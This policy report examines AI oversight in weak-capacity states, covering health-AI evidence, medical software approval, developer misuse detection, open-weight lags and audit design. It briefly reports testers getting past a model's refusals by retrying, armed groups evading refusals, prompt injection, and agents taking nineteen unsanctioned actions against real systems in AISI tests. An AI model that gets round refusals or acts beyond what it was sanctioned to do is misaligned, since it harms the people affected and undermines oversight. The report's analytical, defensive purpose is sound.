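In March 2026, Anja Sautmann, a World Bank economist who also worked on the Kano study, and a colleague used AI to help search more than 280,000 papers. They found 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions, but only 57 tested a tool for frontline health workers with real staff and patient data in a low-resource setting. Of those 57, 17 measured the effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care.

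The World Bank summarises this by saying that 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure effects on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. That figure is easy to misread as describing medical AI in general, but the count of 17 excludes every trial in a well-equipped hospital and every tool for specialists. It shows how little anyone knows about AI in places like rural Nigeria, which makes it the relevant figure for a ministry in a weak-capacity state.

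EVAH's *Research Projects* page lists evaluations it is funding in Africa and Asia, including a randomised trial with frontline workers in the Indian states of Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh. But trials take longer to finish than new models take to appear, so a regulator that waited for trials of the exact model in use would always be several models behind. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, published by Munnee, Malumi and colleagues in November 2026, reported a Nigerian evaluation of ChatGPT-3.5, which was by then about four years old.

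### Answers in other languages

The main studies of AI models' medical answers in African languages are fairly positive. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. In a sample of 524 question-and-answer pairs, the five AI models they tested gave better answers than local clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda. Each of the models' answers cost less than 1/500 as much as a clinician's.

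In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki and colleagues (2025) found that models did better than clinicians on written cases from Kenya. In Rwanda, the models outscored clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Switching to Kinyarwanda lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points, about a third of that lead.

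These are tests of written answers, though, and the Kano study shows how much can go wrong before a good answer leads to good care. Real consultations are also harder to capture than written questions. When researchers in Rwanda tried to use AI to make referral decisions from recordings of health workers' consultations, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete, according to the World Bank.

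Kinyarwanda is also the main language of a whole country, and AI probably does worse in smaller languages, as the translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" suggests. Tests in South Asian languages have found similar gaps. In 2023, researchers found ChatGPT's answers to health questions less accurate and less consistent in Hindi than in English. Newer models have improved a great deal in the larger languages.

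Local developers can try to close the gap by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own examples. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, did this with over 36,000 question-and-answer pairs on maternal health and 9,000 on vaccination. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) reports how two Nigerian physicians rated the results on 200 questions. It concludes that fine-tuning can improve a model if clinicians have curated the data, but can make it worse if the data is poor. Without a test like this one, a ministry could easily assume that a model trained on local examples must be safer for local patients, and nobody would know if that were wrong.

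### How medical software gets approved

Countries that regulate medical software generally treat it as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. They usually sort devices by how much harm a failure could do. The maker of a low-risk product may only have to register it, while the maker of software for detecting tumours has to submit evidence of its accuracy and report failures after the sale.

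Software that advises a clinician often faces lighter regulation. American law, for example, exempts some of it if the clinician can independently check the basis for each recommendation. The exemption makes sense if clinicians catch the software's mistakes. The health workers in Kano could barely tell good advice from bad, so an exemption like this protects patients less where users have less training.

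Most general-purpose chatbots don't go through medical approval, because their makers don't sell them as medical devices. A nurse who asks ChatGPT about a dose is using an unapproved tool, whether in London or Lagos. In London, a pharmacist will probably check the prescription, and the patient can complain to a professional regulator that can investigate. In a village without a pharmacist, there may be nobody to check the dose after the nurse consults the chatbot.

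WHO grades national medicines regulators on four maturity levels. At level 1, a country has only some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2, its system does part of the job. Level 3 regulators are stable and function well, and level 4 regulators are advanced and keep improving. Assessors use more than 250 indicators, covering work such as licensing medicines, inspecting factories, testing samples and tracking side effects. WHO has estimated that about 70% of countries fall below level 3.

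Nine African regulators, not including Kenya's, had reached level 3 by late 2025. Rwanda, which reached it in December 2024, was the clearest example among low-income countries. Ethiopia, which the World Bank long classed as low-income, followed in 2025.

The grades mainly concern medicines and vaccines, so they are only a rough guide to whether a regulator can examine software. A regulator might be good at finding fake malaria pills but employ nobody who can test a diagnostic model. A regulator below level 3 is unlikely to handle software better than medicines, which it has regulated for much longer. It may rely on another country's review of a device, but often no such review exists for a chatbot.

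Regulatory approval wouldn't solve every problem. Babylon Health, a British company, ran a large digital health service in Rwanda until the company collapsed financially in 2023. A regulator that had checked only the software's accuracy would not have foreseen the collapse.

### One error rate, two results

An AI system's error rate does not settle whether it is safe to use. Suppose a system that asks about symptoms and tells people whether they need a hospital misses 10 of every 100 seriously ill patients wherever it is used. In a village with no health worker, where families miss 50 of the 100 on their own, using the system would mean fewer missed patients. In a town clinic, where an experienced clinical officer misses only 5, more patients would be missed once the officer started to rely on the system instead.

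| Seriously ill patients sent to hospital, out of 100 | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village with no health worker | 50 | 90 | 40 more |
| Clinic with an experienced officer | 95 | 90 | 5 fewer |

The AI falls equally short of a perfect service in both places. But it would improve on existing care in the village if it missed fewer than 50 patients, and in the clinic only if it missed fewer than five.

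The officer could also use the AI as a second opinion and send a patient to hospital if either of them flagged a problem. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would together miss only one patient in 200. The clinic would then benefit too, but there would be more false alarms. The Penda officers often ignored the AI, so they were probably closer to using it this way than to relying on it blindly.

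The case for acting quickly is strongest in the village. If its district has 500 seriously ill patients a year, waiting two years for better evidence would mean that 400 people don't go to hospital who would have gone if the AI had been available. A company that delays for fear of liability, or a ministry that delays for fear of blame, could cause more deaths than the AI's errors would.

But the 40 extra patients benefit only if they can reach a hospital that can treat them. If only one family in ten can get there, the gain falls from 40 to 4. False alarms also matter more. If 100 in every 1,000 people who consult the AI are seriously ill, and it wrongly sends 90 of the other 900 to hospital, half of those it sends will have made an unnecessary journey, which a poor family might have to sell an animal to pay for.

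A decline in the AI's performance would also last longest in the village. Suppose an update to the model, or a new disease it wasn't trained on, raises the number of missed patients from 10 to 60. Only 40 would then go to hospital, fewer than before the AI arrived. The clinic's officer would probably notice when patients came back sicker, but the village has nobody to compare the AI's advice with what happened later. Every village using the same model would have the same problem at once, whereas individual health workers tend to make different mistakes.

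With these numbers, the district gains 200 hospital patients a year if the AI works and loses 50 if it fails, so waiting is better only if failure is more than four times as likely as success. A ministry would need to know how many seriously ill people now go undetected in its villages, and few states with weak capacity record that. The comparison should also include other ways to spend the money. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' health. But a doctor costs far more than a chatbot, and many governments can't find doctors willing to live in villages.

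Trials have mostly tested AI as an assistant to a trained person in a well-run clinic, where the possible gains are smallest. One exception may be a hotline in Nigeria that lets rural health workers question an AI system by voice from an ordinary phone. In *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, PATH describes the users as workers who often have no smartphone, internet or expert to call. But even these workers have a diploma, and the patients with the most to gain may be those who have a phone but no health worker to consult.

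## Controls applied from abroad by developers and funders

A patient who turns to a chatbot because no health worker is available depends on a foreign company to have made it safe. That company may also be the first to notice when someone uses the same chatbot for fraud. Aid agencies and development banks have some control too, because they pay for many of the AI systems that poorer governments run. The few governments with real legal power over developers also have some control.

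### How developers catch misuse

Developers can train their models to refuse harmful requests, and can add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Both methods work best when the harm is visible in a single conversation, but a scam worker's friendly messages look harmless on their own. Boko Haram's trained users could usually get around refusals.

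Account checks and monitoring can catch some misuse that refusals miss. A developer can ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity before granting access. Its investigators can then look for accounts that behave alike, such as forty accounts translating the same investment pitch in one evening. If the accounts seem to belong to one operation, the developer can close them all and warn other companies whose services the operation uses.

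OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network that the company investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. The network was probably in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds, and ran romance, investment and gambling scams. Some users also kept records of workers' debts, fines and wage deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI found these signs of forced labour in a region where journalists risk prosecution for investigating it.

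OpenAI closed the accounts and shared information with other companies and unnamed "relevant authorities". These steps may have slowed the fraud, but they would not have freed any of the workers. Telling the local police might have backfired, since some compound managers reportedly knew about raids in advance.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, including a centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia.

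Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) lists spyware in Mali among these cases, and others involved state surveillance. When a government misuses a model, a foreign developer may be the only party willing and able to cut off the government's access.

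The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that only one case involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That case was about distillation, or using one model's answers to train another. This is only mildly reassuring, because Claude Fable 5 came out in June and was available for less than three months of the period.

Threat reports describe what a company caught and chose to publish, so they cannot show how much it missed. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. ChatGPT could still assist more fraud than it prevents, since one scammer's translated message can go to hundreds of people.

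OpenAI reports that large scam centres often respond to a ban by trying to start again with slightly different behaviour. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to find a network, which then needs 2 days to get new accounts. The network would have access 97% of the time. Halving the search time would reduce that only to 94%, but sign-up checks that made new accounts take 30 days to get would reduce it to 67%. In this example, stricter checks matter much more than faster investigation. Sign-up checks are probably weaker where people can easily buy phone numbers registered to someone else.

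### Why small markets get less protection

Safeguards may work less well in languages that developers rarely test. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that test sets for most African languages are thin or missing, so a system can pass every test available to an auditor and still fail its users. A developer that has never tested its model in Kanuri, a major language in the area where Boko Haram operates, cannot know how reliably the model refuses harmful requests in that language. The developer's investigators may also miss a suspicious conversation if none of them reads it. Newer models understand more languages, which should improve their refusals but also makes any harmful answers more useful.

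A developer that detects misuse needs someone to report it to. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but a state with weak capacity may have no office that handles such reports, or the developer may suspect that the office would warn the offenders. The developer can still close the account, but the people behind it can move to another company's model.

Developers have little commercial reason to do more. If a country had 70,000 ChatGPT users, as in the earlier example, and one in twenty paid $20 a month, OpenAI would earn $840,000 a year there, and a few investigators and language specialists could cost more than that. The commercial case is stronger for a language such as Hausa or Swahili, which people speak in several countries.

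Developers have good reason to pursue scammers in Cambodia, because many of the victims live in the developers' largest markets. They have less reason to look for a scheme in which the fraudster and the victims are all in Malawi.

A company may also adjust its safeguards to local law. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of children. According to an opinion piece in Geopolitical Monitor (2026), xAI responded by complying "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". Under that policy, a country is protected only if it has already outlawed such images, and a government that cannot enforce its law has to trust the company to comply.

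### How long a developer's control lasts

Most of these safeguards stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer loses sight of the model's users. It also can no longer strengthen the safeguards in existing copies, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes. The model may still refuse some requests, but people with the weights can often train it not to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by trying again a few times.

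Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but was possibly harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models.

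A closed model's safeguards matter as long as no open-weight model can do the same things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

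The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*. AISI's tests a few months earlier showed a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

If a developer releases a closed model with a dangerous new ability, its safeguards can therefore keep most people from using that ability for perhaps three to seven months. The figure is rough because these scores average many skills, and a particular dangerous one could spread sooner or later than the average suggests. The developer may also have had the ability privately before the release, which would give it more time to warn people.

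An armed group working from a laptop may have to wait longer, since the strongest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Criminals in a city can cheaply rent a server or pay a company that hosts open models. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far.

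This delay helps only governments that use it to prepare. The thinly staffed ministry in the earlier example took 200 days to install a patch, so it would finish at about the time the open-weight models caught up, six to seven months later. Some attackers may be able to attack before a patch is available to install. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

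Developers have permanently lost control over who can use the abilities of older models. Boko Haram's reported successes mostly involved chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and today's best open-weight models are far more capable. Even perfect account checks at every American company would no longer keep the group from getting the level of help those chatbots gave.

### What funders can require

Funders have influence over many public-sector systems, but none over a downloaded model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite an estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year specifically on AI for development, and that about a dozen institutions account for most of it. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's environmental and social rules, which borrowers must follow on projects such as dams, don't mention AI.

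They propose putting five conditions into any grant, loan or contract that pays for an AI system. The funder would require an independent evaluation in proportion to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the system's own budget. Evaluators would assess the system's effects on people rather than the model's test scores. The funder would also include AI risk in its usual vetting, secure the right to publish the findings before anyone knows what they are, and favour tools that don't depend on one company's model.

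The publication condition comes from Eticas's experience, since nobody released its audit of the system that scores children. The Inter-American Development Bank did publish Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors found that when the system flagged a patient, it was right 68% of the time for men aged 18 to 39 but only 39% of the time for women that age. It also missed a disproportionate share of the cases among those women. A nurse who has read the audit can be more wary of a low score for a young woman.

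Funders could afford many more audits. Setting aside 2% of their AI-for-development spending would provide $7 million to $12 million a year, enough for 70 to 120 audits at a hypothetical price of $100,000 each. Fewer than 20 audits and assessments have been published in the past decade.

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas also carried out thirteen assessments with Germany's GIZ in Uganda, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, India and Indonesia. These were less extensive than audits, and most looked at systems early in development, when changes are easy to make. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before any release. For Rwanda's landslide warnings, they recommended adding data on population and construction, so that the risk maps would reflect changes in where people live.

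The team behind a farm-advice chatbot for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar had checked its answers carefully, but had no plan for handling AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to make a model misbehave. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, and the assessors asked who would be responsible if a farmer got bad advice.

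The assessors found something worth fixing in all thirteen systems, which shows that such work is possible with modest means, but not that it made anyone safer. Teams got no certificate, contract or extra funding for following the recommendations, and some may not have had the money to make the changes. A hostile ministry in a much weaker state would be a harder test, since these teams cooperated willingly and none of the six countries was on the World Bank's last list of fragile and conflict-affected situations.

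### Is money the problem?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". Later in the paper, they describe weak institutions as the hardest constraint they meet in the Global South. These claims are compatible if funding limits whether audits get done and weak institutions limit what happens afterward.

The case for funding evaluations is good, since small teams have evaluated systems in countries with few local auditors when somebody paid. But Kenya's government launched its formula for health premiums despite a warning from the health authority's own consultants, so more money for evaluation would not have helped there. A lender that could withhold a payment until the authority fixed the formula might have helped, although stopping money for health insurance hurts patients before it hurts officials.

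Organisations can change behaviour without a regulator by attaching conditions to what they provide. In 2005, medical journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials as a condition of publishing the results, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, 57% reported a positive result before registration became mandatory and 8% did after, which suggests that researchers had been choosing which outcomes to report. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

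Unenforced rules do much less, even in rich places. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software, but fewer than 5% of covered employers published one. A funder can do better by withholding money until an audit is done, but it would also need to choose the auditor itself. Otherwise, a ministry could hire a friendly firm, file a harmless report and collect the next payment, which would be another case of oversight in form only.

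Lack of funding is therefore a good explanation for why there are so few audits, but weak state capacity limits how much good each one does. In a very weak state, a funder might have to spend more on helping the ministry act on the findings than on the audit. The funder's conditions also cover only what it pays for, so they would not apply to police cameras bought with a Chinese loan or to a chatbot on an official's phone.

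### Risks settled before a model arrives

Some risks barely depend on the local state's capacity. Schwab and colleagues point out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the police can't change in Malawi or in most rich countries.

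Schwab and colleagues cite AISI tests in which AI agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people over ten runs. A hospital in a weak state that used such an agent would start with much the same risk of unsanctioned actions as one in a strong state, but it would take longer for somebody to notice and stop the agent. State capacity would therefore affect how much damage each incident does much more than how often incidents happen.

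Local oversight would matter even less to the chance of a disaster that began abroad, such as an epidemic engineered with AI's help or a highly capable system escaping its developer's control. A country with an excellent AI regulator would be no more able to prevent such a disaster than a country with none, although better hospitals would probably reduce deaths.

Regulators in large markets can sometimes make models safer for everyone. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI have this effect. One view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and developers won't want to pay for a different version in each market, so the whole world gets the safer model. The opposing view is that most compliance is paperwork that leaves the model unchanged, and a company can provide that paperwork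 only to Europeans.

Either is plausible, depending on the rule. If a developer retrains its model to comply with EU rules, users in Malawi get the improvement at no cost to their government. If it only files a risk assessment, they benefit little. The Grok case suggests that companies can turn some filters on and off by country.

### Decisions by outsiders

People in Malawi cannot vote out the managers of OpenAI or the board of a development bank. In its coverage of Anthropic's threat report, the American broadcaster WDBO quotes a complaint about "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) write in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that international AI forums often sideline the interests of developing countries.

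The objection has little force when a developer refuses to help someone build a bomb, since almost every population would want it to refuse. It is much stronger when the developer decides which political messages count as manipulation, whether to discuss contraception with a teenager, or whether a movement that one government calls terrorist is a legitimate opposition. Countries disagree about these questions, and people in small markets have the least influence over the developer's answers.

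Mistakes are also harder to correct from a distance. If honest users far outnumber scammers, even a small error rate can mean that many of the accounts a developer closes belong to honest people. A shopkeeper in Lagos who loses an account this way has no local office to complain to. Developers would make this worse if they were especially suspicious of users in countries known for fraud.

But the alternative to foreign control isn't always self-government. In a country whose rulers spy on the opposition, citizens can't vote out their own government either, and many might be glad if a foreign company cut off the government's access to its AI. Their approval wouldn't give the company a mandate, though, and it could change its policy next year without asking them.

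Funders have a somewhat better claim than developers to set controls, because in principle a government can refuse their money and a parliament can debate the conditions. A poor government may not feel free to refuse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also worry about arrangements that supply funding and technology together. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership to support health, education and economic mobility, partly through credits for using Anthropic's models. Many public services could come to depend on one company's model and judge success by that company's own benchmarks, and it is unclear what would happen when the subsidy ended.

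Galdon Clavell and Magaard want people in the affected regions to run the evaluations and help decide what counts as harm. Publishing the results would also let local journalists, courts and opposition parties use findings that a foreign funder had paid for.

Governments with limited capacity can also overrule a foreign developer. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok outright over the sexualised images, and Indonesia did so without the AI ethics council it had been planning since 2020.

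## Oversight that a government with few inspectors can run

The Philippines also blocked Grok, in January 2026. Its communications department used a 2012 cybercrime law, xAI responded by strengthening Grok's safeguards, and the department restored access after five days, according to the World Bank. The government needed no AI law and hardly any inspectors, because anyone with a phone could see the problem.

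A fault like the one in Kenya's health premiums stays hidden until somebody looks for it. A government with only a dozen qualified people can still arrange for someone to look, if it chooses their tasks carefully. Most of the evidence about which arrangements work comes from oversight of pollution, medicines, aviation and tax.

### Auditors who don't need to please the company

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Audit firms had to give up a client after three years, and the regulator could bar firms that lied. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a strict auditor would lose business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, which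 suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator, separate from their experiment with extra inspections. They randomly chose about half of the 473 plants required to have audits in two industrial regions. For those plants, a lottery picked the auditor, and a central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

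Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying, and the new arrangement cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once were more honest under the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result.

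The plants then cut their emissions by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Gujarat's regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme polluters, so honest audits gave only those plants a strong reason to clean up. The threat was credible because about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study. A state that never punishes polluters might get honest reports without reducing pollution.

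Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The researchers estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state. Its software now assigns auditors at random, so no official can choose a friendly one. The plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

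### Applying the design to AI

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that in most outside audits of algorithms, the company under examination pays the auditor. Gujarat's audits had the same flaw, and a government could copy the remedy used there. Companies and ministries that use high-risk AI could pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the national audit office could choose each auditor by lot.

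Repeating a fifth of the audits would take few people, and it could still deter cheating. An auditor who expects a repeat check with probability *r*, and would lose *L* if it exposed a false report, has a financial reason to be honest when:

*r* × *L* > *g*

Here *g* is the bribe for a false report. If *r* is one-fifth, the threat of losing future work worth more than five times the bribe is enough to deter the auditor. Repeat checks may be easier for software than for pollution, which changes from day to day, because a second auditor can run the same test on a stored copy of the model.

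Deciding what to measure is harder. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, but few countries have a limit for how many poor families a welfare system may wrongly reject. Someone has to set one before the first audit. Auditors also have to compare the stored copy of the system with records of real decisions, so that the supplier can't show them a better version than the public gets.

Auditors may be even scarcer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but assigning auditors at random would offer little protection in a country with only two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even audits of the leading developers draw on a small pool of experts, so excluding everyone with industry ties could leave too few. A weak-capacity state would probably have to recruit auditors from across its region and disclose any industry ties they have.

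An AI system could do part of the work, but it may have the same blind spots as the system it examines, especially if both run on the same model. If the system misses a fault with probability *a* and the AI auditor misses it with probability *b*, the chance that both miss it is:

*ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

The correlation *ρ* measures how much two models tend to miss the same faults. If each misses 20% of faults independently, 4% of faults get past both. If *ρ* is 0.5, 12% do. An audit office should therefore use models from different developers where it can.

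### How far a small sample goes

A regulator can also check decisions itself without looking at many of them. If a system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, a random sample of *n* decisions will include at least one error with probability:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

When 2% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision, whether the system has made 20,000 decisions or 20 million. If checking each decision means visiting a family for half a day, one inspector would need 75 days to check the sample.

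A small household survey would have revealed the problem in Kenya, where Lighthouse Reports found that the premium formula overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households. Visits to 30 of these households would have turned up about 24 overestimates. The World Bank recommends repeating such surveys regularly, because a model's accuracy can decline as conditions change. The sample has to include people the system rejected or overlooked.

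Small samples will usually miss rare errors. If an error affects one decision in 1,000, a regulator would have to check about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of finding a case. The regulator would need complaints or automatic records to find such errors.

Automatic records change behavior more when money depends on them. In a study of 344 factories in Surat, Gujarat, every factory had devices that sent live readings of its smoke to the regulator. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to a market where plants trade permits to pollute, and those plants polluted 20% to 30% less than the rest, according to J-PAL. Logs from an AI system would similarly need consequences, such as a repayment for each wrong decision.

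### Using another regulator's review

A medicines regulator with five pharmacists can't assess a new vaccine from scratch. Through regulatory reliance, it can use the assessment of a regulator it trusts, check that the product entering the country is the same one, and then make its own decision. Suppose a full review takes 40 weeks of staff time and a reliance review takes 4. Twenty countries working separately would need 800 weeks. If they all relied on one full review, the total would be 120 weeks, including that review.

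Africa has used several such arrangements, including one run by the World Health Organization and one by Switzerland. *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026) reports that they have brought some products to patients sooner but left regulation fragmented across 55 countries. The African Medicines Agency, which is meant to help reduce this fragmentation, focuses on complex products, vaccines and others of public health importance, and leaves simple ones such as paracetamol to national regulators. Its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, told Adepoju that it will start by working with the stronger national agencies and does not replace any of them.

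The agency has taken a long time to set up. African governments adopted its treaty in February 2019, and it began work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. It inaugurated its technical committees only on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By then 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). South Africa, which has one of the continent's more capable regulators, still had not ratified it in July. The European Commission gave €10 million towards setting the agency up, according to *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*, a page by EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, but Adepoju found no public breakdown of the agency's budget or staff. It is too early to tell whether the agency speeds up approvals or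 makes medicines safer.

Reviews of AI are harder for countries to share than reviews of vaccines, because a vaccine is the same product in Kigali as in Geneva, while a medical chatbot that is safe in French may be unsafe in Kinyarwanda. A weak regulator could accept a foreign review of things that don't vary by country, such as whether the system leaks patients' data, and spend its own time testing the system in the local language and on local cases.

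Models also change after approval. The World Bank notes that even consecutive versions of one model can answer the same question differently. An approval would have to name a version and lapse when the supplier replaced it, and the supplier would have to give notice. Customs officers can't stop an unapproved chatbot at the port as they can a vaccine, because it arrives over the internet. A government can block its website or have app stores remove it, but both measures also cut off honest users.

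Relying on a trusted foreign regulator can also spread its mistakes. Most countries accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. After the second crash, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. A country that relies on foreign reviews should keep its own power to stop a product, since stopping one takes far less expertise than reviewing it.

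### Pressure on weak aviation regulators

Aviation has a way to push weak regulators to improve. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of air safety, including whether they have enough qualified inspectors and fix known problems, and it publishes scores. Since 2006, the European Union has also kept a list of airlines that may not fly there, and it can ban all the airlines of a country whose regulator it doesn't trust.

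The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 after a series of accidents. It readmitted the first few in 2009 and the last in 2018. Indonesia's regulator had a strong reason to improve, since its airlines wanted the routes and the reputation. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo's airlines were on the EU's first list of banned airlines in 2006 and were still there almost two decades later. These cases suggest that pressure from abroad works better on a state that has the means to respond, though Indonesia might have improved without the ban after so many accidents.

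The EU's list of banned airlines would be hard to copy for AI, because countries with weak regulators mostly import it. Europe can ban Congolese airlines, but the Congo has little AI of its own to ban. The threat would be realistic only for a country that sells AI-based services abroad, such as call centres or data processing. ICAO's published scores for aviation safety oversight would be easier to imitate. An international body could check whether each country's AI regulator has staff, takes complaints and ever acts on them, which would make it harder for governments to get credit for a regulator that exists only on paper.

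### Fewer tasks for a new regulator

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call overloading a new organisation "premature load bearing", by analogy with walking on a broken leg before it has healed. Officials who can't both follow the procedure and clear the queue start to skip steps. Companies then learn that the rules are optional, and new staff learn to skip steps too.

Suppose an agency has 12 officials who each work 45 weeks a year, and a proper assessment of an AI system takes one official three weeks. The agency could do 180 assessments a year if it did nothing else. If the law requires assessments of 1,000 systems, each gets less than three days, and the officials will probably just sign the forms. If the law covers only 60 systems in health and welfare, the assessments take a third of the officials' time, leaving the rest for complaints and visits.

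Chowdhury and Das recommend that governments begin with one well-funded regulator with real authority, and with two or three sectors rather than the whole economy. They also want ministries to make their databases compatible and train officials before deploying AI. This advice comes from experience rather than a test, but a small number of inspectors can cover a few sectors more easily than a whole economy.

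A narrow mandate has drawbacks. Lenders or the police may lobby to stay outside it, and the government could leave out the sectors where its own actions do the most harm. An agency that never gets difficult work also won't learn to do it. A reasonable compromise is to start with a few sectors and add another once the agency has shown that it can finish cases in those.

Existing laws can cover some of the gap. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition. Because the company had to ask first, officials could decide from their desks. However, a permit system misses companies that never apply. The World Bank found that 43 of the 121 economies it studied require organisations to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision. Such a duty takes few resources to impose and gives people like the street trader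 with a rejected loan a reason to complain, but it does little unless an office deals with the complaints.

### Rules in the contract

When a government buys an AI system, it can set conditions without passing a law. The contract can require the supplier to log every decision, announce each update and let an independent auditor in. If the supplier breaks these terms, the government can withhold payment instead of trying to collect a fine. In the hypothetical weaker state described earlier, the expected penalty would double if collection were certain. Making payment depend on passing an audit would raise it further, because the supplier would have to prove that the system worked.

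The ministry that chose a system may not want to hear about its faults, as in Kenya. A finance ministry or audit office with the power to withhold payment would have less to lose from bad news. Trade agreements can also obstruct oversight. The World Bank warns that many now protect companies from having to disclose source code and algorithms, and advises governments to keep an exemption for public purchases.

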